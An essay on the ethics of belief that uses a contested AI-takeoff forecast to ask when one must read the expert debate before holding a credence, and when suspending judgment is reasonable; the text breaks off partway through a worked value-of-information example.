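# Judging a contested future risk: whether to read the expert debate first, and when suspending judgment is reasonable

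## The question and the concepts it needs

The ethics of belief is the branch of philosophy concerned with when a person may hold an opinion and when they ought to look for more evidence or hold no opinion. Its standard examples involve things somebody could check, such as whether an old ship is fit to sail. It is harder to judge when an opinion is justified if it concerns the future and experts disagree. One example is AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, while a fast one might take days or weeks.

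Suppose a friend asks a reader how likely a fast takeoff is. The reader has read a few articles on the subject, has a free weekend coming, and would say about one in ten if pressed for a number. The reader could instead reply, or the friend could insist, that nobody should form a view before weighing what the experts have written (the read-first norm). The reader could also say "I suspend judgment." These two replies differ, though both sound modest and people treat them as interchangeable. The read-first norm gives the reader a plan for the weekend, whereas suspending judgment is a state of mind that someone can be in with or without a plan to read.

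The dispute behind these replies goes back to two essays of the late nineteenth century. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old emigrant ship, talks himself out of them, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford held that the man would have been just as guilty had the ship come home safely, because he had stifled his doubts when he should have investigated. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He added that someone too busy to study a question should also have no time to believe an answer to it. The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that Clifford had treated one of our two aims as the only one. We want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and a person who never believes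 anything avoids every error but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. But James defended believing without sufficient evidence only where the evidence cannot settle the matter, where both hypotheses are real possibilities for the person choosing, where not choosing amounts to a choice, and where the stakes are high or the chance will not return. On most scientific questions, he agreed with Clifford that it was wiser to wait.

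### Belief, credence and their neighbours

Clifford and James mostly treated belief as something a person either has or lacks, but the friend asked for a likelihood. Philosophers now distinguish belief from credence, which is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Elizabeth Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), describes belief as regarding something as true, with disbelief and withholding as the alternatives. She believes both that tomorrow will be sunny and that 1 + 1 = 2, but her credence is about 0.9 in the first claim and about 0.9999 in the second.

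Philosophers disagree about whether high credence is enough for belief, and lotteries show why. Someone with one ticket in a fair hundred-ticket lottery should have a credence of 0.99 that the ticket will lose. If that were enough for belief, the holder should believe the same of every other ticket, and so, it seems, believe that all hundred will lose, while knowing that one will win. Some philosophers conclude that the holder should be very confident of losing without believing it. Others keep the link between belief and high credence and deny that a person who believes each of many claims must also believe that they are all true. On either view, the reader's one in ten is a credence of 0.10 in fast takeoff, and the remaining 0.90 covers both slow takeoff and no takeoff. Whether the reader also believes that there will be no fast takeoff is a separate question.

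Suspended judgment means being neutral on a question one has considered. In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Conee give the example of whether the number of ducks in the world is even. Anyone who thinks about it has equally good evidence for odd and for even, so they should neither believe nor disbelieve that it is even. Someone who has never heard of AI takeoff is not suspending judgment about it, because they have never considered it. Philosophers disagree about what this neutrality consists in. Jane Friedman argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it.

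A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief one already holds. *Epistemic Defeaters* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of someone who spoons white crystals from a bowl marked "sugar" into their coffee and then tastes salt. The label was a good reason to believe that the bowl held sugar until they tasted the coffee.

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable a person's judgment is, and it bears on the question being judged only through that reliability. In an example from Christensen's *Higher Order Evidence* (2010), a student solves a logic puzzle and then hears that the coffee contained a drug that leaves people with only a 50 per cent chance of solving such puzzles correctly. The news isn't about the puzzle, and the student's proof may be flawless, but the student now has a reason to be less sure of the answer.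 Christensen also counts disagreement among competent, well-informed thinkers as higher-order evidence. If two people who have read everything about the takeoff question still disagree, their disagreement is evidence about how far to trust anyone's judgment on the matter, not evidence about computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find, and it works from cases.

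*AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, a community site where much of the argument has taken place, describes takeoff as the change from some threshold of general ability, often "human-level", to a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Takeoff would be fast if an AI matched a good human engineer in January and far surpassed every engineer by February, and slow if the same change took twenty years.

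### Four questions in one

The two replies to the friend's single question bear on at least four questions: what attitude the reader should have now, whether to inquire further, whether to state an opinion in public, and how to act if a decision is due.

People confuse attitude and inquiry more often than any other pair of these concepts. Feldman and Conee hold that the justified attitude at a given time is the one that fits the evidence the person has then, however they got it. They defend this against a case from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which a headstrong young physicist presents a theory and ignores a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith says that the physicist's belief in his theory is unjustified from then on. Feldman and Conee reply that it depends on what the physicist noticed. If he was so lost in admiration of his own paper that he never realised anyone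 was objecting, his evidence hasn't changed, so his belief is as justified as it was before, however badly he behaved as an inquirer. If he noticed that his colleague was objecting, that fact is itself evidence against the theory, even if he took in none of the details. The reader is closer to the physicist who noticed, since even a few articles show that a debate exists.

The duck example also shows that whether to suspend judgment and whether to inquire are separate questions. A person can be right to suspend judgment about the number of ducks and right not to inquire, since nobody has a duty to count them. A person can also hold a firm credence and have excellent reasons to check it.

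Clifford deliberately combined two kinds of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) finds in his essay a duty that applies at a given moment (to have sufficient evidence for whatever one believes) and duties that extend over time, such as gathering evidence and staying open to more of it. Both can be real duties, but someone can meet the first kind and neglect the second. For example, they might hold no more confidence on Friday evening than a few articles support, then spend the weekend at the beach instead of looking for more evidence.

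Stating a belief in public can affect other people. In Clifford's second story, agitators on an island publicly accuse members of a minority religion of stealing children, and a commission investigates and clears the accused. Clifford imagined someone defending the agitators' belief but condemning their conduct, on the grounds that however convinced they were, they should have examined both sides before attacking anyone's character. He granted that this was right as far as it went. The takeoff case is milder because nobody's reputation is at stake, but holding a belief still differs from stating it publicly. A reader who privately thinks "one in ten" misleads nobody, but if the number appears in a newspaper column, people may assume it came from study. The reader can avoid much of this problem by saying where the number comes from.

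Action is also separate from attitude. Clifford's shipowner objects that he could be perfectly certain of his ship and still think it his duty to have her examined before trusting so many lives to her, and that position is coherent. People can also act without believing. Clifford, the strictest writer on the subject, wrote that in many cases it is a duty to act on probabilities even though the evidence does not justify belief, partly because acting is how people get better evidence.

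Clifford objected to separating the questions. He argued that someone with a strong belief on one side cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt, and that a belief that never influences what its holder does is hardly a belief. This is probably true of people, and it is a good reason to be careful about which opinions one settles into before reading. But the questions can still be different even if their answers influence one another. The objection also applies less to someone who knows that their credence of 0.10 rests on a few articles than to someone with a conviction to defend.

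The read-first norm requires reading the expert debate before forming a view and, by implication, before making public statements. It also requires having no credence in the meantime, which is awkward for a reader who already has one, and it doesn't cover what to do if a decision is due before the reading is finished. "I suspend judgment" answers only the question about attitude, not the questions about inquiry, public statements and action.

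### Why contested future risks are hard cases

No AI takeoff has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, as an insurer does with house fires. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in which machines design better machines, and according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) the idea remained theoretical for over half a century. It is now the declared aim of at least one company, Recursive, but there are still no outcomes to study. The lack of past cases also makes the experts harder to judge, because nobody has a scored record of forecasting takeoffs comparable to the thousands of past forecasts on which a weather forecaster can be scored.

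In place of a record there are long arguments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the central loop, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement: one AI system creates a better one, which creates a better one again, and so on. For this to produce a fast takeoff, AI must first become able to do the research that improves AI. Each round must then yield enough to keep the next one going, and the rounds must follow one another quickly. Suppose someone divides the argument into five steps and asks of each how likely it is if the earlier ones hold. At 0.9 a step, the whole chain comes to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.8 a step it comes to about 0.33, and at 0.6 to about 0.08. The reader's 0.10 corresponds to roughly 0.63 a step. Few people could tell from a handful of articles whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.8, and the difference multiplies the final answer by four.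 (If there are other routes to the same outcome, the product for one chain is too low as well.)

The published disagreement concerns several of these steps. An appendix to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys it. The philosopher David Chalmers defends an argument for an intelligence explosion, while David Thorstad and others answer that such arguments rely on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. Other critics point to diminishing returns or to physical limits on self-improvement. The survey cites more than a dozen works in a few paragraphs. One is the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for which LessWrong refers newcomers to an entire e-book. All this is too much to read in a free weekend, and the literature is still growing. One recent addition, *What if automating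 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has more than twenty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as from universities.

The stakes would be high if the risk were real. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as one reason for worry that AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research and society's ability to understand and respond. High stakes are a reason to read the literature, but it is too long to finish, and the reader cannot simply adopt the experts' answer when the experts have not agreed on one.

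### A decision with numbers

Suppose the reader runs a small firm and can buy a fallback arrangement that costs 1 unit of money. If takeoff is fast, the firm loses 20 units unless it has the fallback, which prevents the whole loss. If takeoff is slow or never comes, the firm has time to adapt and loses nothing. Real precautions are rarely this effective and real losses are rarely this simple, but these assumptions make the arithmetic easy to follow.

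| | Loss if takeoff is fast (credence 0.10) | Loss if it is not (credence 0.90) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do without it | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by the credence that it will occur. Without the precaution, it is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2 units. With the precaution, the reader has a certain cost of 1 unit. At a credence of 0.10, buying the precaution therefore saves the reader 1 unit on average. The expected losses are equal when 20*c* = 1, where *c* is the credence, so the precaution is worth buying only if *c* is above 0.05.

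The table has two rows, and suspending judgment does not add a third. James called such a choice "forced". A reader who declines to form an opinion and therefore buys nothing ends up in the bottom row, along with everyone who is confident that takeoff will not be fast. So does a reader who spends the weekend reading the experts, if the offer closes on Saturday.

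## What unread arguments do to an opinion

Pat, a well-read sixteen-year-old, picks up B. F. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior*, which defends behaviorism. Behaviorism explains what people do by their surroundings and their history of reward and punishment. She spends months looking for a flaw in the book, finds none, and becomes a convinced behaviorist. Then she hears that a scientist named Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviorism and that some psychologists and linguists found his criticisms persuasive, but she doesn't know what the criticisms are.

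Joe Milburn (2023), in *Unpossessed Evidence*, uses Pat to introduce a problem about what philosophers call unpossessed evidence, which a person knows or suspects exists but has not examined. Pat's reasons for being a behaviorist are the same as last week, yet it no longer seems reasonable for her to take behaviorism for granted. The reader who gives fast takeoff a credence of 0.10 after a few articles is in a similar position, but holds a milder opinion and has known from the start that there was more to read.

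### Is what one has read a fair sample?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne set out the problem in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) and in his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). In one example, Sammy read a dozen articles and a couple of books in graduate school and concluded that free will is compatible with determinism. Years later, she sees several dozen library books on the question that she has never opened, some of them arguing against her view. In another, Holden once had carefully considered views on government spending and economic growth. Fifteen years later, he types a few keywords into a search engine and gets thousands of results.

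Ballantyne offers several arguments that people like Sammy and Holden should doubt their opinions. The one that matters most here concerns how they came by the evidence they have:

1. I know that a large body of evidence bears on the question.
2. I have seen only a small part of it, and my belief rests on that part.
3. I have no good reason to think that the part I have seen is a fair sample of the whole.

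It follows that I have a defeater for my belief. Unless I have something to set against the defeater, the belief is unreasonable.

Ballantyne borrows the idea of a fair sample from statistics, where a sample is fair if every possible sample of the same size was equally likely to be selected. Sammy's reading fails this test because her teachers were far more likely to assign some articles than others. The third premise is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only that Sammy ought to suspend judgment about whether her reading was skewed, even if she has no reason to think it was.

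Philosophers call this kind of defeater undermining. Tasting salt in the coffee is a reason to think that the bowl did not hold sugar. Hearing that a child has been swapping the kitchen labels makes the label worthless as a guide, but it is no reason to think that the bowl held salt. Similarly, doubts about how Sammy's reading list came about weaken her grounds for thinking that free will and determinism are compatible, without suggesting that they are incompatible.

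The way arguments are selected can greatly affect what a reader can infer from them about the whole literature. Suppose a reader has met five arguments about a claim, all in its favour, and is comparing two hypotheses: that 80% of the arguments in the literature support the claim, and that 20% do. If the reader came across the five at random in a large literature, the chance that all five would be favourable is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, on the first hypothesis and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, on the second. The five arguments then favour the first hypothesis by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if an advocate of the claim chose them, all five would be favourable on either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and they are no evidence about the balance of the literature.

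Usually the reader doesn't know which of these happened. The ratio then depends on how likely the reader thinks it is that an advocate did the choosing:

| Credence that an advocate chose the five arguments | Ratio favouring "80% support the claim" over "20% do" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 32 to 1 |
| 0.10 | about 4 to 1 |
| 0.50 | about 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 |

A one per cent suspicion that an advocate chose the arguments removes most of the force of the evidence, and a reader who has no idea whether one did is left with almost no evidence. This supports Ballantyne's claim that being unsure whether a sample is fair is enough to weaken the evidence it provides. The agreement among the five arguments is also a reason for suspicion. A reader who began with a credence of 0.10 that an advocate had chosen them, and who thought the two hypotheses equally likely, should raise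 that credence to about 0.40 on finding all five on the same side.

However, the calculation only counts arguments, and a reader can also judge their quality. If the best five arguments a capable advocate can find are weak, that is some evidence against the claim.

### What Milburn rejects and what he keeps

Milburn thinks Ballantyne has misunderstood what makes a sample of evidence good. A pollster wants a random sample because it tends to have the same mix of opinions as the population. But a representative sample of evidence can mislead, because a single finding can overturn the answer that most of the evidence favours. In the example above, 80% of the arguments could support a claim that one of the others proves false. Random selection also isn't a good way to learn about a literature. Milburn expects people to prefer twelve classic articles and two classic books on free will, recommended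 by specialists with opposing views, to twelve random articles and two random books. Most of the random selection would be mediocre work that philosophers have rightly forgotten.

He is right about this, and the third premise is too strong as it stands. Neither his recommended list nor an advocate's is random, but people who disagree with one another chose his, and that difference matters. So a reader needs some reason to think that whoever selected the arguments was not selecting for one side. Sammy may have such a reason if her teachers assigned both sides. A reader whose articles on AI takeoff all came from one website, or from links in one another's footnotes, probably doesn't.

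Milburn also rejects Ballantyne's 2015 argument that people who have missed most of the evidence have very likely missed a defeater, meaning evidence that would undermine their belief. Isa, a historian of philosophy, knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease, although she has seen almost none of the medical research. Not having seen the research gives her no reason to think it contains a defeater. Everyone lacks most of the evidence on almost every subject, so we can't use that lack alone to tell good opinions from bad ones.

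Effingham and Price, a philosopher and a medical statistician, similarly argue that merely knowing further scientific studies exist should not lower anyone's credence in the original finding. One has to know what those studies found. In one example they discuss, a vat holds a million dice, of which 1% always roll a six and the rest are fair. Suppose someone takes a die at random and rolls a six. The probability that it is loaded rises from 1% to about 5.7%. A friend then mentions that she has rolled the same die once more and written down the result. If she rolled a six, the probability will rise to about 27% when the result is read. If she rolled any other number, it will fall to zero. The chance that she rolled a six is about 21%, so the average of the two possible probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 21% of 27%, or about 5.7%. Until someone reads the result, the right figure is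 therefore still 5.7%.

The same holds for unread books. If the reader expects the unread literature on takeoff to lower their credence on balance, they should lower it now. If they have no expectation either way, their credence should stay at 0.10, though it may change a lot once they start reading. If the friend with the die had reported only her sixes, however, the problem would be with the rolls already seen, which is the problem Ballantyne raises.

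Milburn thinks a better explanation is that Pat has learned that people worth taking seriously have evidence she lacks and think it refutes her view. He calls such people respectable inquirers, meaning people with a reasonable chance of interpreting their evidence correctly and a real chance of being right because of it. They needn't be her equals or more reliable than she is. If Pat knows of respectable inquirers who reject behaviorism based on evidence she hasn't seen, she has a defeater for believing it outright.

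Someone who believes a claim outright takes it for granted in all their reasoning. They can therefore argue that, since the claim is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and can safely be ignored. Sometimes this is fine. A man in a second-hand bookshop finds Samuel Rowbotham's 1865 treatise on the flat earth, full of figures and charts, and puts it back unread because he knows that the earth is roughly a globe. Pat can't dismiss Chomsky unread unless she has independent grounds. A reliable source might tell her that his objections fail, or she might learn that he has a record of announcing refutations that turned out to be wrong. Her months studying Skinner don't count as independent grounds, because Chomsky claims to have answered Skinner's arguments.

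By this reasoning, someone who has read only a few articles about takeoff shouldn't believe outright that there will be a fast takeoff, or that there won't be. Published philosophers argue on both sides, and the reader hasn't seen most of what they say. But the reader can hold a credence of 0.10 without taking either answer for granted. Milburn accepts that knowing about unread evidence may be a reason to hold a belief slightly less confidently, but he denies that one can keep repeating the reasoning until no confidence is left. For example, there is always a tiny chance that a person is short of oxygen and thinking nonsense without noticing. Once they have allowed for that chance, thinking about it again gives them no further reason to doubt.

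Advice to be "less confident" or to "be humble" about an unread literature is ambiguous for someone whose credence is already low, because it could mean raising the credence or lowering it. An undermined argument should stop affecting the credence, which should then move back towards its earlier value. Suppose a reader started at 0.30 and a few sceptical articles brought them down to 0.10. If they learn that a committed sceptic picked the articles, they should move back up towards 0.30. If a second reader started at 0.02 and enthusiasts brought them up to 0.10, they should move back down towards 0.02. In the earlier example of the firm, the precaution was worth buying at any credence above 0.05, so only the second reader should change their decision.

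### From lower confidence to a duty to read

Suppose Ballantyne is right that Pat should be much less sure of behaviorism. She can lower her confidence without reading Chomsky. Ballantyne's argument is about how much weight she should put on the evidence she has. It doesn't imply that she must read him, or that she should have no credence until she does. The read-first norm requires a further premise about a duty to gather evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether there is such a duty and what kind it would be.

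Richard Feldman, one of the two evidentialists who discussed the headstrong physicist, denied that we have an epistemic duty (one that comes from the aims of believing well) to gather more evidence. In his 2000 article "The Ethics of Belief", which has the same title as Clifford's essay, he held that the epistemic question is what to believe given the evidence one has now. Whether to gather more depends on what one cares about, what else one could be doing, and what might happen to other people. So a shipowner who skips an inspection may do something terrible, but the wrong is moral rather than epistemic. On this view, a minister drafting a law could still have a strong duty to read about takeoff, because of the job and the possible harm, but the friend who asked an idle question over dinner can't invoke that duty.

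Richard Hall and Charles Johnson took nearly the opposite position in *The Epistemic Duty to Seek More Evidence* (1998). They argued that anyone whose goal is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods has a duty to seek more evidence about every proposition of which they are not certain. This would supply the premise that the read-first norm lacks, but it would also require the reader to investigate every other uncertain matter, including the number of ducks in the world, the causes of the Thirty Years' War and whether the neighbours are happy. Even if other duties can override this one, it gives no reason to start with AI takeoff, and it doesn't forbid having a credence while the search goes on.

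Sanford Goldberg ties the duty to what other people may expect. In a conference abstract published by Ruhr University Bochum, he argues that a person sometimes should have known something even though her evidence at the time didn't put her in a position to know it. For example, patients rely on their doctor to keep up with medical journals, so if she stops reading them, the studies she misses count against her in a way they don't count against her patients. Similarly, in the takeoff case, a columnist who writes about AI every week or an adviser who is paid for an opinion on it has given others reason to expect that they know the main arguments, unlike a private person whose friend asks what they think.

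In a later article, *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg warns against drawing too much from the famous examples in the philosopher Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973). In one, a woman reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, and she doesn't know that everyone around her has since heard false denials. Many people share Harman's intuition that she doesn't know that the leader is dead. Some epistemologists have concluded that evidence she never saw also makes her belief unjustified. Goldberg points out that Harman wouldn't have accepted this step, because he thought her belief was justified even though it fell short of knowledge. Her situation also differs from Pat's, since she has no idea that there is anything to find out.

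Mona Simion gives the most demanding recent account in *Resistance to Evidence*. She argues that people have an epistemic obligation to take up evidence that is easily available to them, and that failing to do so is a malfunction, as when lungs fail to take in the air around them. In her view, the function of our cognitive systems is to produce knowledge, which they can't do without the right input. She rejects Goldberg's social account because it would let a community's bad expectations determine what people ought to know. She rejects Feldman's moral account partly because moral blame usually requires that the person was in a position to know better, which is what the account has to explain.

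One of Simion's cases involves Gabriel, a sexist scientist who stops listening whenever a female colleague speaks. He has run two experiments with opposite results and suspends judgment on his hypothesis. His colleague Dana then tells him that one of the experiments has a serious flaw, but he doesn't listen. Simion uses the case against the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that whether to take up a question at all is outside the theory of knowledge, much as an exhausted tennis player's decision to go home is "not a tennis decision; it is a life decision." If Sosa were right, she says, Gabriel would be as justified in suspending judgment after Dana spoke as before, which she thinks is clearly false.

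Gabriel's case shows that a person can't protect an opinion by refusing to listen. But Gabriel only had to listen to one decisive sentence from Dana, who was standing in front of him. Much of the takeoff literature is free online, but it takes weeks to read, and nobody can say in advance which page matters. Simion's duty covers a person who ignores a friend saying "those articles left out the main objection, which is this", but it is much less clear that it covers someone who hasn't read a dozen books.

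Another of Simion's cases counts against the read-first norm. Neda hears from reliable experts that vaccines are safe, but she suspends judgment because scientists are sometimes wrong and she wants to do her own research. Simion treats this as resistance to evidence, because the experts' testimony is excellent evidence. So when experts agree, insisting on reading the arguments before forming any view can be a way of ignoring their testimony.

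*Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, which defends the view that justification depends on one's evidence, offers a compromise in which people are obliged to form the attitude that fits their evidence only if they want to answer the question or have some obligation to answer it. If this is right, the reader who doesn't care about takeoff may leave the question alone. Someone who has decided to answer the friend should give an answer that fits what they have read. Whether they should read more first depends on what the answer is for and how much time and effort the reading would take, as the next section discusses.

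### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl defends the opposite of the read-first norm for some questions. He argues that we can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true, and therefore that an argument against it is misleading, even if we can't say what is wrong with the argument. In such cases, he thinks we should not engage with the argument open-mindedly, meaning that we should not be willing to lose confidence if we spend time with it, every step seems compelling, and we find no flaw.

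Fantl's *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies* (2024) gives the argument in three steps. First, knowledge can survive an encounter with an argument you can't fault. Second, if you know a fact that is a decisive reason to do something, you should do it. For example, if you know the glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. So if you know an argument is misleading, you should disregard it.

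The argument depends mostly on its first step, which trick proofs make plausible. Most people can't immediately find the error in a well-disguised "proof" that 2 = 1 (usually a division by zero), but this shouldn't make them less sure that 2 is not 1. In his review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl distinguishes two ways of defending a belief against an argument. One can find the error in the argument (a targeted defence), or point out that, given everything one knows, there must be an error somewhere (a holistic defence). He thinks Ballantyne shows convincingly that people rarely have a targeted defence on controversial questions, but does much less to show that they lack a holistic one.

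Fantl adds that an amateur can find it easier than an expert to keep knowledge in the face of an argument that seems flawless. Amateurs often miss flaws, so an amateur's failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is good. Suppose that an amateur misses the flaw in a bad argument 90% of the time and an expert 20% of the time, and that neither finds a flaw in a good one. If both start with a credence of 0.05 that an argument is good, then look for a flaw and find none, the amateur should move to about 0.055 and the expert to about 0.21.

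Ballantyne and Fantl debated this in a 2024 symposium on *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in the journal *Dialogue*. In *Let Me Think About It More* (2024), Ballantyne agrees that a person may read an article by industry-funded scientists denying that smoking causes cancer, find no flaw in it, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks this is because the person knows what the experts have concluded and has reason to suspect the scientists of bias. Fantl also allows knowledge to rest on how obvious something seems. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious hasn't been trained on a representative sample of the facts, so it is right only by luck. He adds that amateurs who think about their position should find little comfort in it, because they are still confident only because they haven't done the work that would force them to change their minds.

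Fantl replies that a person doesn't have to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. Amateurs also often have far more than a feeling to go on. Most people, for example, have strong enough support to know that the earth goes round the sun, even if they meet a clever argument against it. He answers the second objection by saying that an amateur could just as well reason that the argument would naturally look worrying to someone who doesn't understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake.

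Ballantyne's last objection, which matters more, is that a rule for people who know they are right doesn't help people who only think they know, and on controversial questions it is hard to tell the two apart. Fantl grants that people can misapply his principle, but says that this doesn't make it false. It is safe to pull the trigger if the gun is empty, even though people who wrongly think a gun is empty sometimes kill someone. This is a fair defence of the principle's truth, but it means accepting that the principle can't guide people until they have settled whether they know, which is usually what the argument is about.

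In a second review, *Review of Knowing Our Limits* in the magazine *The Philosopher*, Fantl also makes a political argument against lowering confidence. If people should doubt their beliefs whenever there is a mass of contrary material they haven't read, then anyone with money can make them doubt by paying for the material. Historians have documented companies doing this with second-hand smoke and climate change. Strong belief gives some protection against such campaigns. He admits that a true principle can still be exploited, so this doesn't prove Ballantyne wrong. But the threat is a good reason to ask who produced an unread literature before giving its size any weight.

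Fantl's permission doesn't help the reader who is asked about takeoff, because it applies only to someone who knows that an argument's conclusion is false. This reader doesn't know that there will be no fast takeoff, and admits as much by giving it one chance in ten. Unlike the question of whether the earth goes round the sun, this one has no settled expert view, no past cases, and no observation that makes one answer plain. Someone who finds a fast takeoff obviously absurd is relying on the kind of untrained feeling that Ballantyne distrusts, on a question where nobody's feelings have ever been checked against an outcome. Fantl himself says that the way to criticise such a person is to show that they don't have the knowledge they claim, which isn't difficult in this case.

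Chris Ranalli argues in *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief* that people may set aside theoretical arguments they can't fault if those arguments threaten convictions tied to their close relationships, such as the belief that a partner loves them. This permission also doesn't cover most people's opinions about the speed of AI progress, which are seldom tied to such relationships.

So a reader who lacks knowledge can't dismiss the unread arguments in Fantl's way, but they may still have other reasons not to read them, such as having no use for the answer.

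### Two popular defences of not reading

In a 2006 blog post, *The Courtier's Reply*, the biologist P. Z. Myers gave a well-known defence of rejecting a view without reading all its literature. Reviewers had complained that Richard Dawkins wrote *The God Delusion* without studying enough theology. Myers answered with a parody in which a naked emperor's courtier scolds a critic for not having read the learned treatises on the emperor's boots and feathered hat. The critic claims that the emperor has no clothes, and no number of treatises that assume the clothes exist can refute that.

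The defence is sound only when the unread works assume the disputed point rather than argue for it, and someone who hasn't opened any of them may have trouble telling which they do. Theologians would say that some of what Dawkins skipped argues for the existence of God. The writing on AI takeoff includes both kinds. A paper on how governments should respond if AI improves itself within weeks may simply assume that it will, and someone who doubts that premise can skip the paper. But the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky and Thorstad's attack on the growth assumptions are about whether the premise is true, so doubting it is not a good reason to dismiss them unread.

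Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offered a different defence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes reading books of pseudohistory, including those of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets. Each book convinced him until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him until he read the reply. Reading several such authors eventually helped, because their theories contradicted one another yet all seemed to have overwhelming evidence. He realised that he found false theories convincing. He concluded that in fields he didn't know well, he should often keep his existing view, however good the argument against it seemed.

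This resembles Fantl's point about amateurs, but it requires only that a person be a poor judge of such arguments, not that they know the conclusion is false. If someone finds 95% of skilfully written books convincing whether or not the books are right, being convinced by one is no evidence that it is right. The read-first norm would achieve little for such a person, because their opinion would depend on which book they read last. But they can't trust the feeling of being unconvinced either, so they have to fall back on their earlier opinion or somebody else's, and Alexander's argument doesn't show that the earlier opinion was any good.

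Both defences bear on a recent dispute about whether someone who has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and little else may call its case unconvincing. In the book, written for general readers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. They put further answers to objections online.

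Anyone who has read the book carefully may say that it didn't convince them. Saying that the case for the conclusion fails is a much larger claim, because it covers versions of the argument that the person hasn't seen. Respectable inquirers think that some of those versions work, so Milburn's argument applies. Saying that the conclusion is false goes further still, since a bad popular book can argue for a true conclusion.

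A reader's failure to be convinced is evidence against a conclusion, but probably weak evidence. Suppose a layperson would find a short popular book on a contested risk unconvincing 60% of the time if its conclusion were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A reader who started with a credence of 0.10 in the conclusion and was not convinced should lower it to about 0.08. These percentages are invented, but any plausible pair would be fairly close together, because short books leave things out whether or not their conclusions are true.

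Readers the book convinced have a similar problem, because they heard the case from two of its strongest advocates, who also provided the online answers. Whether or not the book convinced them, readers would probably find a chapter by a well-informed critic more useful than another hundred pages by the same two people.

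## When reading more is worth the cost

A chapter by a critic takes an evening to read, and the whole dispute about AI takeoff would take weeks. How much of it to read depends on how much the reader could gain, and a theorem helps to work this out. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, published a short proof two years later that a rational person never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had made much the same argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had made it in a note he never published.

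### Good's theorem

The theorem applies to people who maximise expected utility, which means they choose the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by how likely they think it is. If reading takes no time, effort or money, the expected value of reading before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing now. It is higher only if they might learn something that would change their choice.

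In symbols, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the reading, exactly one of which will occur. P(Eₖ) is the person's present credence that result *k* will occur, and EU(*a* | Eₖ) is the expected utility of option *a* given that result. Then:

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(*a* | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(*a*)

The left side is the value of reading and then taking whichever option is best given the result. The right side is the value of the best option now. The left side can't be smaller. The present expected utility of the option that looks best now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. After any result, the person can still take that option or switch to one that has come to look better, so each term in the average stays the same or goes up.

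True evidence can lead to a worse decision. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 to them. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. The average for going out rises to 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. The theorem allows for such cases and implies only that the person should expect the gains from evidence to make up for them.

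### A weekend's reading in numbers

In the earlier example, the reader owns a small firm, has a credence of 0.10 in fast takeoff, and can pay 1 unit for a precaution against losing 20. The precaution is worth buying at any credence above 0.05. The reader now guesses that a weekend spent reading the literature has a 1 in 4 chance of raising the credence to 0.30 and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to 1/30 (about 0.033).

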